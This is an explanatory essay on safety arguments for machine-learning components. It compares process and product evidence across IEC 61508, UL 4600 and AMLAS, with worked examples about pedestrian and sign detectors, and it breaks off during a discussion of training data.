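# Combining Process and Product Evidence in Safety Arguments for Machine Learning

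## What a safety argument is, and two kinds of evidence for it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for systems such as reactor protection systems, aero-engines and railways. The practice spread in Europe as regulators stopped relying on compliance with prescriptive codes and made developers and operators responsible for arguing that their systems were safe. Kelly described this shift in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003).

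Engineers now also write safety cases for systems with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Process evidence covers how developers made such a component, including the data they collected, their training decisions, and their tools, staff and reviews. Product evidence covers the finished component, including test results, proofs, inspection of its internals and field records. In a hybrid assurance argument, both kinds support the claims. UL 4600, a standard for judging the whole safety case of an autonomous product, and AMLAS, a method for building the argument for one learned component stage by stage, both lead to hybrid arguments. The dispute about how the two kinds of evidence fit together began with ordinary software, before UL 4600 or AMLAS existed.

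### A small example

Suppose a carmaker has a pedestrian detector, a neural network that marks the people in images from a car's front camera so that the car can brake. (The figures here are illustrative.) The carmaker's top claim is that the detector is safe enough for emergency braking on city streets, in daylight, at up to 50 km/h. These are the conditions in which its makers intend it to operate, called its operational design domain (ODD). The evidence is a test report showing that the detector missed the pedestrian in 12 of 20,000 video clips, each with one pedestrian within 30 metres of the car.

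The report alone does not establish the claim. Someone also has to argue that 30 metres is far enough and that 12 misses in 20,000 is few enough. The distance is enough if the car reacts within half a second and brakes hard, because it then stops in about 21 metres. The whole argument also depends on assumptions, such as that the lens is clean and that the clips resemble the streets where the car will drive.

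Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language for laying out such reasoning. Its current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers. The main symbols would apply to the detector as follows.

| Element | Shape | In the detector's safety case |
| --- | --- | --- |
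| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | "The detector is safe enough for emergency braking in its ODD" |
| Strategy (how sub-claims support a claim) | Parallelogram | "Argue from stopping distance and miss rate" |
| Solution (a pointer to evidence) | Circle | The test report on 20,000 clips |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | City streets, daylight, up to 50 km/h |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | "The lens is clean" |
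| Justification | Oval marked J | Why 30 metres is the right distance to test |

Arrows run from each goal down to whatever supports it. A diamond under a goal means that nobody has supplied the support yet.

Drawing the argument does not make it valid. Safety arguments are rarely deductive, as Habli, Hawkins and Kelly note in *Software safety* (2010). The premises make the conclusion probable, not certain. Confidence in a goal therefore depends partly on whether the evidence is sound and partly on how strongly it would support the goal if it were sound. The figure of 12 misses might be wrong because the testers used an old version of the software. Even if the figure is right, it might reveal little about children if few appear in the clips.

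### Sorting the evidence

Most of the items a carmaker could offer as evidence for the detector are clearly either process or product evidence, but a few are hard to classify. In the table, "verification data" means test data that the developers never see and that testers use only to check the finished model.

| Item | Kind | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records of where and when the team collected training images | Process | Describes the making of the detector |
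| Labelling instructions and annotators' training records | Process | Same |
| Log of training runs, settings and data versions | Process | Same |
| Miss rate on the verification data | Product | Measures the finished detector |
| Proof that slight dimming cannot remove a detection from a given image | Product | Concerns the finished detector's behaviour |
| Inspection of which image regions drive its outputs | Product | Examines its internals |
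| Missed pedestrians per million kilometres in service | Product | Measures it in the field |
| Access log showing that developers never saw the verification data | Process | Describes people's conduct, though it supports a product test |
| Audit that finds 2% of training labels wrong | Process | Measures an ingredient, not the detector |
| Service record of the previous version | Depends on the version | Product evidence for the old detector; for the new one, a sign of what the same team's process has produced before |

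The access log is hard to classify as process or product evidence because it records nothing about the detector's behavior, yet its only use is to support a measurement of that behavior. The log matters because, if developers had tuned the network on the test clips, a low miss rate would show only that the network performs well on those clips.

The UK's Defence Standard 00-56 separated "direct" evidence, such as tests and analysis, from "process" evidence of good practice. Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly objected to that split in a chapter of *The Safety of Systems* (2007), edited by Redmill and Anderson. They argued that whether evidence is direct depends on the claim it supports. On that view, the access log is direct evidence that the test was fair but only indirect evidence that the detector is safe.

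### Standards that prescribe a process

For decades the usual way to certify software was to certify the process used to develop it. The best-known example is IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems. Analysts first work out how much risk a safety function must remove, which sets its safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 corresponds to a dangerous failure rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per hour, and SIL 4 to one between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 1 corresponds to a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 per demand, and SIL 4 to one between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

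With hardware, engineers can check such figures against failure statistics, because parts corrode and wear out at random. Software fails when an input triggers a fault in its design, and testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates no lower than 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour. So for software the standard prescribes techniques for each level, with more rigorous methods at higher levels, and the developer shows compliance. DO-178B, long the standard for airborne software, similarly used lists of objectives. It stated that a software level does not imply a failure rate.

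Critics of this approach object to inferring a failure rate from the techniques used. Habli and colleagues describe a large inductive gap in this inference, because good methods do not necessarily produce software with the required failure rate. They cite the safety consultant Felix Redmill, who considered the match between methods and levels a value judgement, and John McDermid of York, who found that the evidence did not support the assumption that processes for higher levels yield fewer failures, though he did not regard that assessment as conclusive. The computer scientist John Rushby caricatured the logic of integrity levels in his slides: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried" (Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*).

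There is also some practical evidence. Sofia Guerra and Luke Hinde of the consultancy Adelard assess off-the-shelf digital devices for nuclear plants, and they have found significant weaknesses in the development of a system that already held a SIL 3 certificate (Guerra and Hinde, in *The Role of Certification in the Safety Demonstration of COTS EDDs*). This shows that a certificate can be misleading, but they don't report how often this happens, and Adelard sells assessments of this kind.

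Guerra and Hinde also explain why the same process can leave more faults in one product than in another. In their "barrier model", programmers introduce faults in proportion to the length of the code, and each review or test removes a share of those that remain. Suppose programmers introduce 20 faults per thousand lines, a design review catches half, module tests catch 60% of the rest, and integration tests catch 75% of what is left. One fault per thousand lines survives. A sensor with 5,000 lines of code then ships with 5 faults and a controller with 500,000 lines ships with 500, though both makers followed the same procedures. Under standard assumptions, the guaranteed minimum time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of faults, so for the same time in operation the controller's guaranteed minimum is a hundredth of the sensor's. IEC 61508 does not adjust its verification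 techniques for the length of the code. Guerra and Hinde add that no one has gathered the data that would show whether the techniques it requires achieve the reliability it specifies.

### The case for judging the product

Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010), in *On Software Certification*, concluded that certifiers should focus mainly on evaluating the product. They noted that regulators of baby walkers publish tests specific to walkers, such as measuring the force needed to tip one that has stopped against an obstacle, and run them independently rather than auditing the factory's design reviews. Yet regulators judged pacemaker software by generic standards for how companies develop software.

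They argue that a good process gives a statistical guarantee about its products as a whole, but no guarantee about any particular one. They compare this with trying someone for murder on circumstantial evidence alone. When an ordinary engineering prediction fails in an experiment, either the experiment was faulty or the theory was false. A prediction from process evidence can also fail because the evidence does not hold for the particular product, and in their view no refinement of the process removes that possibility.

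They give three reasons why software engineers relied on process evidence instead. A bridge that carries ten tonnes will carry nine, but a program that handles the inputs 9 and 11 correctly can still crash on 10, so even a huge number of tests leaves gaps. Engineers also had no agreed way to measure a program's dependability, and process audits were already respected because of their use in manufacturing.

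Their main industrial example is the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario. In 1988 the Canadian regulator was unsure whether to license the station's reactor shutdown system, the country's first to be controlled by software. On the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, the regulator required proofs of correctness alongside other checks, and the utility delivered more than twenty large binders of proofs. The regulator granted the licence but ordered a redesign to make the software easier to maintain. For the new version, engineers wrote the requirements as mathematical tables from the start and used a proof tool to check the design against them. Licensing went much more smoothly, which Wassyng and colleagues attribute largely to early agreement on what the regulator would receive and evaluate. The example therefore supports the case for clear product evidence, but it also shows how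 much a deliberate process helped produce that evidence.

Wassyng and colleagues still give process a role. Certifiers would require a fixed set of documents, as if from an idealised development process, and judge those documents and the software without considering how well the real process ran. Wassyng and colleagues concede that the measurements a product-focused regime needs do not yet exist for software. Product tests also cover only what their designers thought of. For example, the early static tests for baby walkers could not show whether a walker would fall down an unguarded staircase.

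### Attaching process arguments to product evidence

Habli and Kelly accept the complaint about compliance but still use process evidence. They keep the main argument entirely about the product and support each item of evidence in it with a separate process argument showing why that item is trustworthy.

Their example is the control system of a sheet-metal press. The top goal is that the control logic contains no faults. One strategy is to argue that the logic satisfies every safety requirement; another is to argue that it is free of every identified software hazard. A concrete goal further down is that the press halts if the operator's controls jam in the "on" position. Two solutions support this goal. One is the results of black-box tests, which compare inputs with outputs without examining the code. The other is an analysis of the controller's state machine, a model of its possible states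 and the moves between them. So far, the argument contains nothing about quality procedures.

Habli and Kelly then show how a critic could undermine both solutions. The people who designed the press might also have tested it and repeated their own misunderstandings. The tests might have run on an earlier version of the code. The state machine might not match the real software, or the tool that analysed it might have a bug. So the black-box results need a separate argument, with goals of its own:

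- the testers are qualified and independent of the design team;
- the test cases cover every defined safety requirement;
- the testers ran them on the final code and the target hardware, and analysed the results;
- configuration control, the record of which version is which, ties the results to the software that goes into service.

The state-machine analysis needs a similar argument about whether the engineers are competent, the tool dependable, the notation clear and the model accurate. In GSN, engineers make the connection with an "away goal", a symbol for a claim supported in another module of the safety case. They can therefore write the argument about configuration control once and refer to it from both places.

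The same treatment applies to more than test results. The press argument covers only hazards that someone has identified, so the list of hazards needs an argument that the search for them was competent. Tests and formal analysis do not count as independent support if the same people produced both in the same environment. A certificate of compliance with a general quality standard such as ISO 9001 is not enough to establish any of this, because it does not concern these particular tests or this particular list.

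In the 2010 paper, Habli and colleagues add that the rigour of the process behind an item of evidence should match the confidence that the evidence must provide in the product argument. This reverses the order of work in IEC 61508, where the integrity level determines the techniques, which then produce the evidence. Habli and colleagues start with the safety claim, use it to decide what evidence is needed, and then set the rigour of the process to suit that evidence.

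An obvious objection is the effort required, since a large safety case may cite hundreds of items. Habli and Kelly suggest sharing modules, attaching one process argument to a whole strategy, and giving detail only for the claims that matter most. A harder objection to answer is that they support the scheme only with reasoning and constructed examples. They present no failure records to show that systems approved using such safety cases are safer, and no scale for how much to lower confidence when, for example, the testers turn out not to be independent.

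The scheme also leaves out some uses of process evidence. Guerra and Hinde, who likewise recommend combining the two kinds of evidence, use weaknesses in the development process to decide where to test a device hardest. They also use a rigorous process as evidence that the device has no unintended behaviour, which is a claim about the product itself, including its behaviour on untested inputs. This second use becomes important when a system is built by training.

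### What training changes

A neural network is a formula with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given an image x and weights w, it computes an output f(x, w). At the start the weights are typically random and the outputs useless. For the pedestrian detector, developers supply images in which people have already marked every pedestrian. A training program runs a batch of images through the network and computes the loss L, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the marked answers. It works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

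w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step many times, commonly until results on images held back from training stop improving. The developers then freeze the weights, so they can test the model and deploy it unchanged.

Nobody writes down how to recognise a pedestrian. In the metal press, a reviewer can trace "halt if the controls jam" from the requirement to a transition in the state machine and then to lines of code, but no design document links "detect people in wheelchairs" to particular weights. The data serves as the specification, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), and it is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs.

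This removes much of what process-based standards rely on. Code review and requirements tracing can do little with a file of weights, and the barrier model's count of faults per thousand lines of code has no equivalent. Product evidence is also harder to get. The Darlington engineers could prove things about their software because they could state its required behaviour in tables, but nobody knows how to define "a pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Proof methods for neural networks exist, but the National Academies describe them as limited to narrow kinds of disturbance and unable to scale to large, deep networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

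Tests can only sample the possible inputs, because there are too many to cover. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. A test on 20,000 clips supports a claim about other scenes only if the network behaves similarly on similar inputs and the clips resemble what the car will meet. For example, the National Academies describe a system meant to tell bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background to identify bears. The system would have passed if the testers had drawn their pictures from the same snowy collection.

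So for a learned component, records of data collection describe the closest thing the component has to a specification, and they help a reader judge how far to trust a good test result. Habli and Kelly's layout can already accommodate the second use, but the first needs process evidence inside the main argument about the component, where they had placed only product evidence.

All of this assumes that the training's content and end point can be set in advance. The detector's developers can list their images before they start and decide when to stop. In open-ended training, new tasks, environments or goals appear during training, so nobody fixes its content or end point beforehand. Suppose a team trains a simulated robot to walk while a second program builds the ground it walks on. The ground is flat at first. Whenever the robot crosses it reliably, the program adds a ditch or a steeper slope,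 for example, and the robot trains on the result. Two runs with different random starting points can produce quite different terrains. Before a run, the team can document the terrain-building program and any limits on it, but they can list the terrains only afterwards, from a log. The team can still freeze a snapshot and test it like any other network, but if training continues, the next snapshot will be a different product with a longer history.

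## UL 4600: a standard for judging a whole safety case

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit American standards organisation, published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020. The standard covers self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. Its third edition, UL (2023), was still current in mid-2026.

Unlike IEC 61508, UL 4600 leaves most techniques to the developer and gives criteria for judging the resulting argument. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence covering essentially everything that matters for safety. It also requires a few process steps, such as keeping a log of hazards, but developers may compile the log by any reasonable method. They may also cite conformity with other standards, including IEC 61508, so a process certificate can serve as one item of evidence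 in the larger argument.

The safety case covers the "item", which is broader than the vehicle. If the carmaker put its pedestrian detector into a driverless taxi, the item would include the taxi, its maintenance and any cloud service that plans its routes. UL 4600 assumes that no human supervises the driving, and it does not cover how well a safety driver or remote operator would supervise it.

The project grew out of a UL event in April 2018, a month after an Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Michael Wagner, chief executive of the safety company Edge Case Research, spoke there. His colleague Philip Koopman, who was also at Carnegie Mellon University, became the lead technical contributor. A panel of 31 experts approved the text, as Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reported. They came from developers such as Uber and Aurora,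 as well as from insurers, universities, the US Department of Transportation and the Center for Auto Safety.

### Prompt elements and the snow example

Each clause of UL 4600 contains a requirement and a list of "prompt elements", which are conditions, risks, practices and pitfalls for the developer to consider. Examples include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre tread on fresh black asphalt. Each prompt is graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The prompts take up most of the first edition's 281 pages.

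Developers can set aside topics that don't apply to their vehicle, and UL expects them to add hazards of their own. Wassyng and colleagues conceded that product tests cover only what their designers thought of, and the lists partly remedy this weakness.

A developer can deal with a difficult prompt by excluding it from the ODD. However, the developer must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk. UL illustrates this with snow. Suppose a taxi company decides that its cars will not operate in snow. Snow can still start during a trip without any forecast of it, so the safety case needs two further claims:

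- a car caught in snow can end its trip by stopping in its lane;
- such snow is so rare in that location that the added risk from occasional stops is acceptable.

The first claim needs product evidence, such as trials of the car stopping in snow. The second needs an estimate of how dangerous a stop is, as well as weather records, which are neither process nor product evidence because they describe the city.

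Suppose the company runs 100 taxis, and unforecast snow falls during service twice a year. If every taxi stops each time, the fleet makes 200 stops a year. If one stop in 10,000 leads to an injury, the exclusion causes one injury every 50 years on average. The company still has to argue that this rate is acceptable and, if the one-in-10,000 figure came from a simulator, that the simulator was accurate enough.

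The exclusion also affects training. The first claim depends on the car recognising that it is snowing and stopping without hitting anyone, so the team may need training data for snow, which it might otherwise leave out because snow is outside the ODD.

### Perception, machine learning and training data

Clauses 8.3 to 8.5 of UL 4600 cover sensors, perception and machine learning. The December 2019 voting draft is public (UL, 2019), and most of its text is identical to the first edition. *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, by Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, applies the first edition to a driverless train in a thought experiment. The train's perception modules detect obstacles, read signals and check for passengers near the doors.

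For conventional sensors, they judged clause 8.3 equivalent to existing railway standards. The table gives their reading of the main requirements of the other two clauses, sorted here into process and product evidence. The "ontology" is the set of categories the system must distinguish, such as adults, children and luggage trolleys.

| What the developer has to show | Clause | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
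| The test data are well documented and under configuration control | 8.4 | Process |
| The test data cover the ODD without bias | 8.4 | Process |
| The system assigns objects to the right categories | 8.4 | Product |
| It copes acceptably with objects outside the ontology | 8.4 | Product |
| The pass criteria for the tests are sufficient | 8.4 | Neither; this is a justification of the test |
| The training and test data do not overlap | 8.5 | Process |
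| The training data cover the ontology without bias, and include rare events with severe consequences | 8.5 | Process |
| Errors do not cluster in particular categories | 8.5 | Product |
| Correct answers come from the right features | 8.5 | Product |
| The system works well beyond the training and test data | 8.5 | Product |

Several process items support a particular product item. For example, a team could check the training data for people in wheelchairs and then measure whether the finished system misses them more often than it misses other people. The feature check is meant to catch a system that recognises a child by the doll in its arms, much as the bear detector relied on snow.

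Haxthausen and colleagues call test data "unbiased" when its cases are spread evenly over the kinds of object in the ODD. An even spread helps to expose a weak category, but it distorts the overall error rate. If a detector misses 10% of wheelchair users and 0.1% of other pedestrians, it will miss about 5% of all pedestrians in a test set with equal numbers of each, but only about 0.2% on a street where 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs. A developer who wants to forecast performance in service from the test result therefore has to reweight it or collect a second test set.

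If the system kept learning in service, the developer would have to show that the learning could never affect safety. Haxthausen and colleagues consider this very difficult. They recommend retraining only as a maintenance task, with a new evaluation before the system returns to service.

UL revised the standard's requirements for sensors and object tracking in the second edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022).

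### Who checks the case

UL 4600 requires a self-assessment and an independent assessment. In the self-assessment, experts from the development team examine the technical substance of the case. An independent assessor then mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable, according to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), an unofficial guide. The independent assessor can work for the same company, although Koopman encourages developers to hire an outside firm.

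This means the most thorough technical review can come from people who helped build the vehicle. They understand the design, but they may miss the same flaws they missed while building it. Habli and Kelly had this worry about designers who test their own press. UL Solutions' *UL 4600 edition 3 updates incorporate autonomous trucking* calls an independent third party "a crucial element for safety". UL Solutions sells such assessments, so it has a commercial interest in that view.

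The public may learn nothing from either assessment. The assessment report covers how far the developer has met the standard's requirements, not the contents of the safety case, and the developer does not have to show the case to outsiders. A company that conforms gets no special certificate and does not have to announce that it conforms. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that "the only people that know about it are the people in the room" when the assessor signs off.

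### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a field measurement that shows when a claim in the safety case stops holding. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Edge Case Research, gave three uses for SPIs: checking whether the vehicle behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the case are true, and whether field data look as expected. When an SPI raises an alert, the developer finds the cause and fixes it, which may mean changing the vehicle, the training data, an operating procedure or the safety case itself.

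The taxi company could count unforecast snowfalls during service, but to choose an alarm level it needs to know how many would make the claim false. Suppose it has argued that it can accept at most one injury every 20 years from these stops. At one injury per 10,000 stops, that allows 500 stops a year, or five snowfalls for a fleet of 100. A sixth snowfall in the same year would make the claim false.

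If the company published only "alarm above five", readers couldn't tell whether five was a sensible limit or how to change it when the fleet grew. With 200 taxis, the limit would be two. The count also wouldn't reveal an error in the other assumption. If stops were three times as dangerous as the company thought, two snowfalls would cause more harm than it had accepted without setting off the alarm. The company would need another SPI, such as near misses per stop, to detect that.

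This kind of reasoning is easy to leave out. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) suggests tracking the ratio of near misses in road tests to accidents that the safety driver prevented, but it does not derive a value at which a particular claim would fail. Attaching each SPI to a claim does give the developer an obvious place to record the reasoning and an assessor a reason to look for it. But an assessor who mainly checks completeness and traceability is more likely to notice a missing explanation than a poor one.

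### Positive Trust Balance

Koopman and Wagner wrote their paper to address a circular problem. Fatal crashes are so rare that a developer would probably need billions of miles of road tests to show with confidence that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. In practice, only large-scale deployment can supply that much data, but the developer needs the data to be confident that deployment is safe.

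Positive Trust Balance is a proposal to launch on a reasonable expectation of safety and then use field data to reduce the uncertainty. Suppose human drivers in some city cause 10 injury crashes per 10 million miles. A developer's best estimate for its own cars is 6, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20. The developer could not launch if it had to be confident of beating human drivers. Under Positive Trust Balance, the estimate of 6 could justify a launch if the developer had done well at testing, engineering, field monitoring and building a safety culture.

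Testing should go as far as is reasonably practicable. Koopman and Wagner imagine a campaign of 10 billion simulated miles, built from 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. Even a perfect result would leave doubt, because the recordings would lack many of the rarest events. Each kind of event might be very rare, but together they could still occur fairly often.

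Engineering rigour supplies process evidence. Developers should follow established standards for conventional software. For machine learning, where good practice is still changing, they should at least show that they avoided known mistakes, such as training on the data meant for validation. Koopman and Wagner argue mainly that a developer who used questionable practices would struggle to justify a claim that the car is safe, though they don't treat good practice as proof of safety.

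Once the cars are in service, the developer monitors them closely and responds to every incident, including near misses. If near misses are much more common than crashes, tracing and fixing their causes can raise confidence before many crashes occur. A small pilot can also gather evidence before full deployment. Safety culture matters because a company could use the promise of later updates to justify launching an unfinished car. Koopman and Wagner explicitly reject that excuse.

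The safety case is weakest at launch. The test results and engineering records already exist, but the company has only promised to monitor the system in the field, and the main reason to believe it will is its safety culture. Process evidence about the organisation therefore has to substitute for product evidence that will arrive later. Until then, passengers and other road users bear the risk that the estimate was too optimistic.

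Koopman and Wagner would answer that conclusive evidence before launch is probably unattainable, and that delay does harm if the cars would have prevented crashes by human drivers. That is a good argument against demanding certainty, but it doesn't show how much uncertainty is tolerable. They set no limit on uncertainty at launch and give no method for working out how much engineering rigour or a good culture should reduce it. The paper also has no field data of its own, so crash records from deployed fleets are a better test of the idea.

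### What conformity establishes

UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable risk levels, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. A company aiming to halve the human crash rate and one aiming only to match it could both produce a conforming case. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, gave its top-level claim as "sufficiently safe to be on public roads". Under UL 4600 alone, the author of the case decides what "sufficiently" means.

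UL treats the level of risk society should accept as a legal and policy question outside the standard's scope, and it expects standards for particular products to build on UL 4600. This division of labour is sensible if a regulator or another standard sets the level. Otherwise the developer sets it, possibly in a document that no outsider reads.

A well-formed case can also contain a false premise. Haxthausen and colleagues describe a train with two perception channels for each task, one using a neural network and the other conventional methods. They treat the channels' failures as independent because the methods differ, so they multiply the failure probabilities. On that assumption, if each channel missed one obstacle in 1,000, both would miss the same obstacle one time in a million.

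But suppose all the misses happen in thick fog, which affects 1% of scenes, and each channel misses 10% of obstacles there. Each channel still misses one in 1,000 overall. Even if the channels fail independently within the fog, both now miss one obstacle in 10,000, a hundred times the earlier figure. An assessor checking for completeness would find an independence claim with a justification attached. To find the mistake, the assessor would need to know how the two channels behave in fog.

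UL said in The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard* that "conformance with this standard is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle." It argued that the standard promotes more rigorous engineering and that developers should use it alongside other standards and test methods. The claim about rigor is plausible, since listing many hazards and requiring explicit claims makes some omissions easier to notice, but it is a claim about engineering practice, not a measured reduction in crashes.

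UL 4600 also leaves developers to decide what a safety case should look like. In 2021 Koopman said that creating examples was an ongoing project. In February 2026 Product Safety Letter listed a proposed change to UL 4600 called "Open autonomy safety case", a name similar to the title of Wagner and Carlan's paper *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (2024). The standard's technical committee scheduled a meeting for 23 April 2026 to discuss proposals that included an annex with an example safety case, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 2023 edition was still current in mid-2026, so the example had not yet appeared in a new edition.

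## AMLAS: an argument built stage by stage for one learned component

UL 4600 lists what the safety case for a driverless taxi has to cover but leaves the design of the argument to the developer. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, supplies a ready-made argument for a single learned component, such as the taxi's pedestrian detector. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out AMLAS as six stages that run alongside development.

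In each stage, the developers complete an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks for the details of their component. Together, the completed diagrams form the component's safety case. They refer to lettered artefacts, which are documents, datasets and other files. Borg and colleagues counted 34 artefacts in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), an AMLAS safety case for part of an emergency braking system.

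The table lists each stage's main artefacts and the claim that the stage supports. An "ML safety requirement" is a system-level safety requirement restated as a measurable property of the trained model.

| Stage | Main artefacts | Claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements allocated to the component | G1.1: the component satisfies these requirements in its defined environment |
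| 2. Requirements | ML safety requirements; results of validating them | G2.3: the ML safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated ones |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and a report justifying them; three datasets; data generation log; validation results | G3.1: the data are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | The model; model development log; internal test results | G4.1: the development of the model is sufficient |
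| 5. Verification | Verification results; verification log | G5.1: the model satisfies each ML safety requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Erroneous behaviour log; integration test results | G6.1: the allocated requirements still hold once the component is in the system |

The order of the stages is not strict. If verification shows that a detector fails in low sun, for example, the developers may have to go back and collect more images or change a requirement.

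### From 50 metres to a bounding box

One of the guidance's main examples is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. In stage 1, the developers use the safety requirements for the whole car to work out what its object detector must contribute. They decide that when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct positions. The same requirement would apply to a detector with no learned parts. It also depends on the rest of the car, since a second, independent way of detecting pedestrians could reduce what the developers need from this detector.

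The figure of 50 metres comes from Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. They assumed that a car travelling at 60 km/h can comfortably slow by about 20 km/h per second on a damp road, and concluded that it needs around 50 metres to stop. But a car braking at that rate averages 30 km/h over the three seconds it takes to stop, so it covers only 25 metres. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in three seconds without braking. The other 25 metres would be a reasonable allowance for reaction time, but Gauerhof and colleagues give the whole 50 metres as the distance needed to stop.

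In this case the discrepancy makes the requirement stricter. If it had made the requirement less strict, the AMLAS argument would not have exposed it, because the stage 1 pattern contains an explicit assumption, A1.1, that the allocated requirements are correct. Hawkins and colleagues leave the evidence for that assumption to the safety case for the whole car.

Engineers can't directly measure whether a neural network "identifies pedestrians in their correct positions", so in stage 2 they write measurable ML safety requirements. The detector marks each pedestrian with a rectangle on the image, called a bounding box. In the guidance's example, this box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. If the smallest box is 40 by 100 pixels, the detector's box can be at most 44 by 110.

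This restatement loses much of the original meaning. A detector that never drew a box would satisfy it, and so would one whose boxes left out people's legs. The limit could also be too loose. If the car judged distance only from the height of a box, a box 10% too tall would make a person 50 metres away appear to be about 45 metres away. Gauerhof and colleagues wanted positions to be correct to within 50 centimetres, although their car could also measure distance with a stereo camera. In their paper, the 10% limit was one of several requirements for accurate data, including one that each box contain the entire pedestrian.

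The guidance adds other requirements that close some of these gaps. Its performance requirements say, for example, that the detector must detect any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and place a specified feature within 5 pixels of its actual position. AMLAS also calls for robustness requirements, which concern inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. The detector must work in all the lighting conditions it will meet and find people whatever their pose.

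Claim G2.3 is that the ML safety requirements preserve the intent of the original ones. Developers can support it with expert reviews or simulations. For instance, they could feed a simulated car bounding boxes that are all 10% too tall and check whether it still stops in time. If the requirements are wrong, a detector could pass every test in stage 5 and still be unsafe, because those tests measure the model against the requirements.

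*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the same York group, gives another example, a stop-sign detector. The detector must detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, have less than a 1% chance per frame of reporting a sign that isn't there, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres. The paper translates all three requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how well its boxes fit.

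A detector could reach 0.90 while finding fewer than 95% of the signs, because good precision can make up for some of the misses. Paterson and colleagues say the developer must show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements. Keeping a separate limit for each requirement would be simpler, and the 2021 guidance had already warned against relying too heavily on a single measure.

### Where process evidence attaches

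The main line of the argument runs from G1.1 to G2.2, the claim that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements, and then down to the verification results from stage 5. The arguments about data and learning attach to the side of G2.2 at "assurance claim points", which mark where a reader needs more reason for confidence, in this case in the data and model that the claim refers to.

This is similar to Habli and Kelly's scheme for the sheet-metal press, and Habli also co-wrote AMLAS. However, the side arguments in AMLAS have to establish more. The training data make up much of the model's specification, so the data argument also has to show that the developers specified the right behaviour.

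### Four properties of the data

Stage 3 produces three datasets. Developers use the development data to create models and the internal test data to compare them, and they keep the verification data apart for stage 5. The requirements for all three datasets concern four properties.

| Property | Meaning | Example from the guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | The data match the intended conditions of use | Images show the road from roughly the position of the car's own sensors, not from the air |
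| Completeness | The data cover the range of those conditions | Images include sunlight, cloud, rural roads lit by headlights and urban street lighting |
| Accuracy | Labels and measurements are correct | Labellers record each pedestrian's position as the part of the body closest to the road |
| Balance | Important groups are not too rare in the data | 93.6% of the patients behind a kidney-failure model were male, though doctors would use it for both sexes |

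Covering every combination of conditions in the data quickly becomes impractical. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a system that recognises 43 classes of road sign. Seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction give 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A check might find no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The developers would then have to collect one or explain why the gap is acceptable.

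Accuracy can depend on small differences in procedure. In one study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, an eye-disease model's errors fell by 30% when its labels came from three specialists resolving their disagreements instead of voting. A record of how people labelled the images is therefore useful process evidence, but someone should also check a sample of the labels.

Developers also have to use judgement when the available data don't match the requirements. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so the developers have to remove irrelevant signs. The camera is also different, although they judge its performance to be comparable. Their balance requirement is for equal numbers of every sign in the UK's Highway Code, but some wildlife warnings are too rare, so they merge these into one class. Merging them probably makes little difference to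 detecting stop signs, but the detector can no longer tell one of these warnings from another, and the data still don't strictly meet the original requirement.

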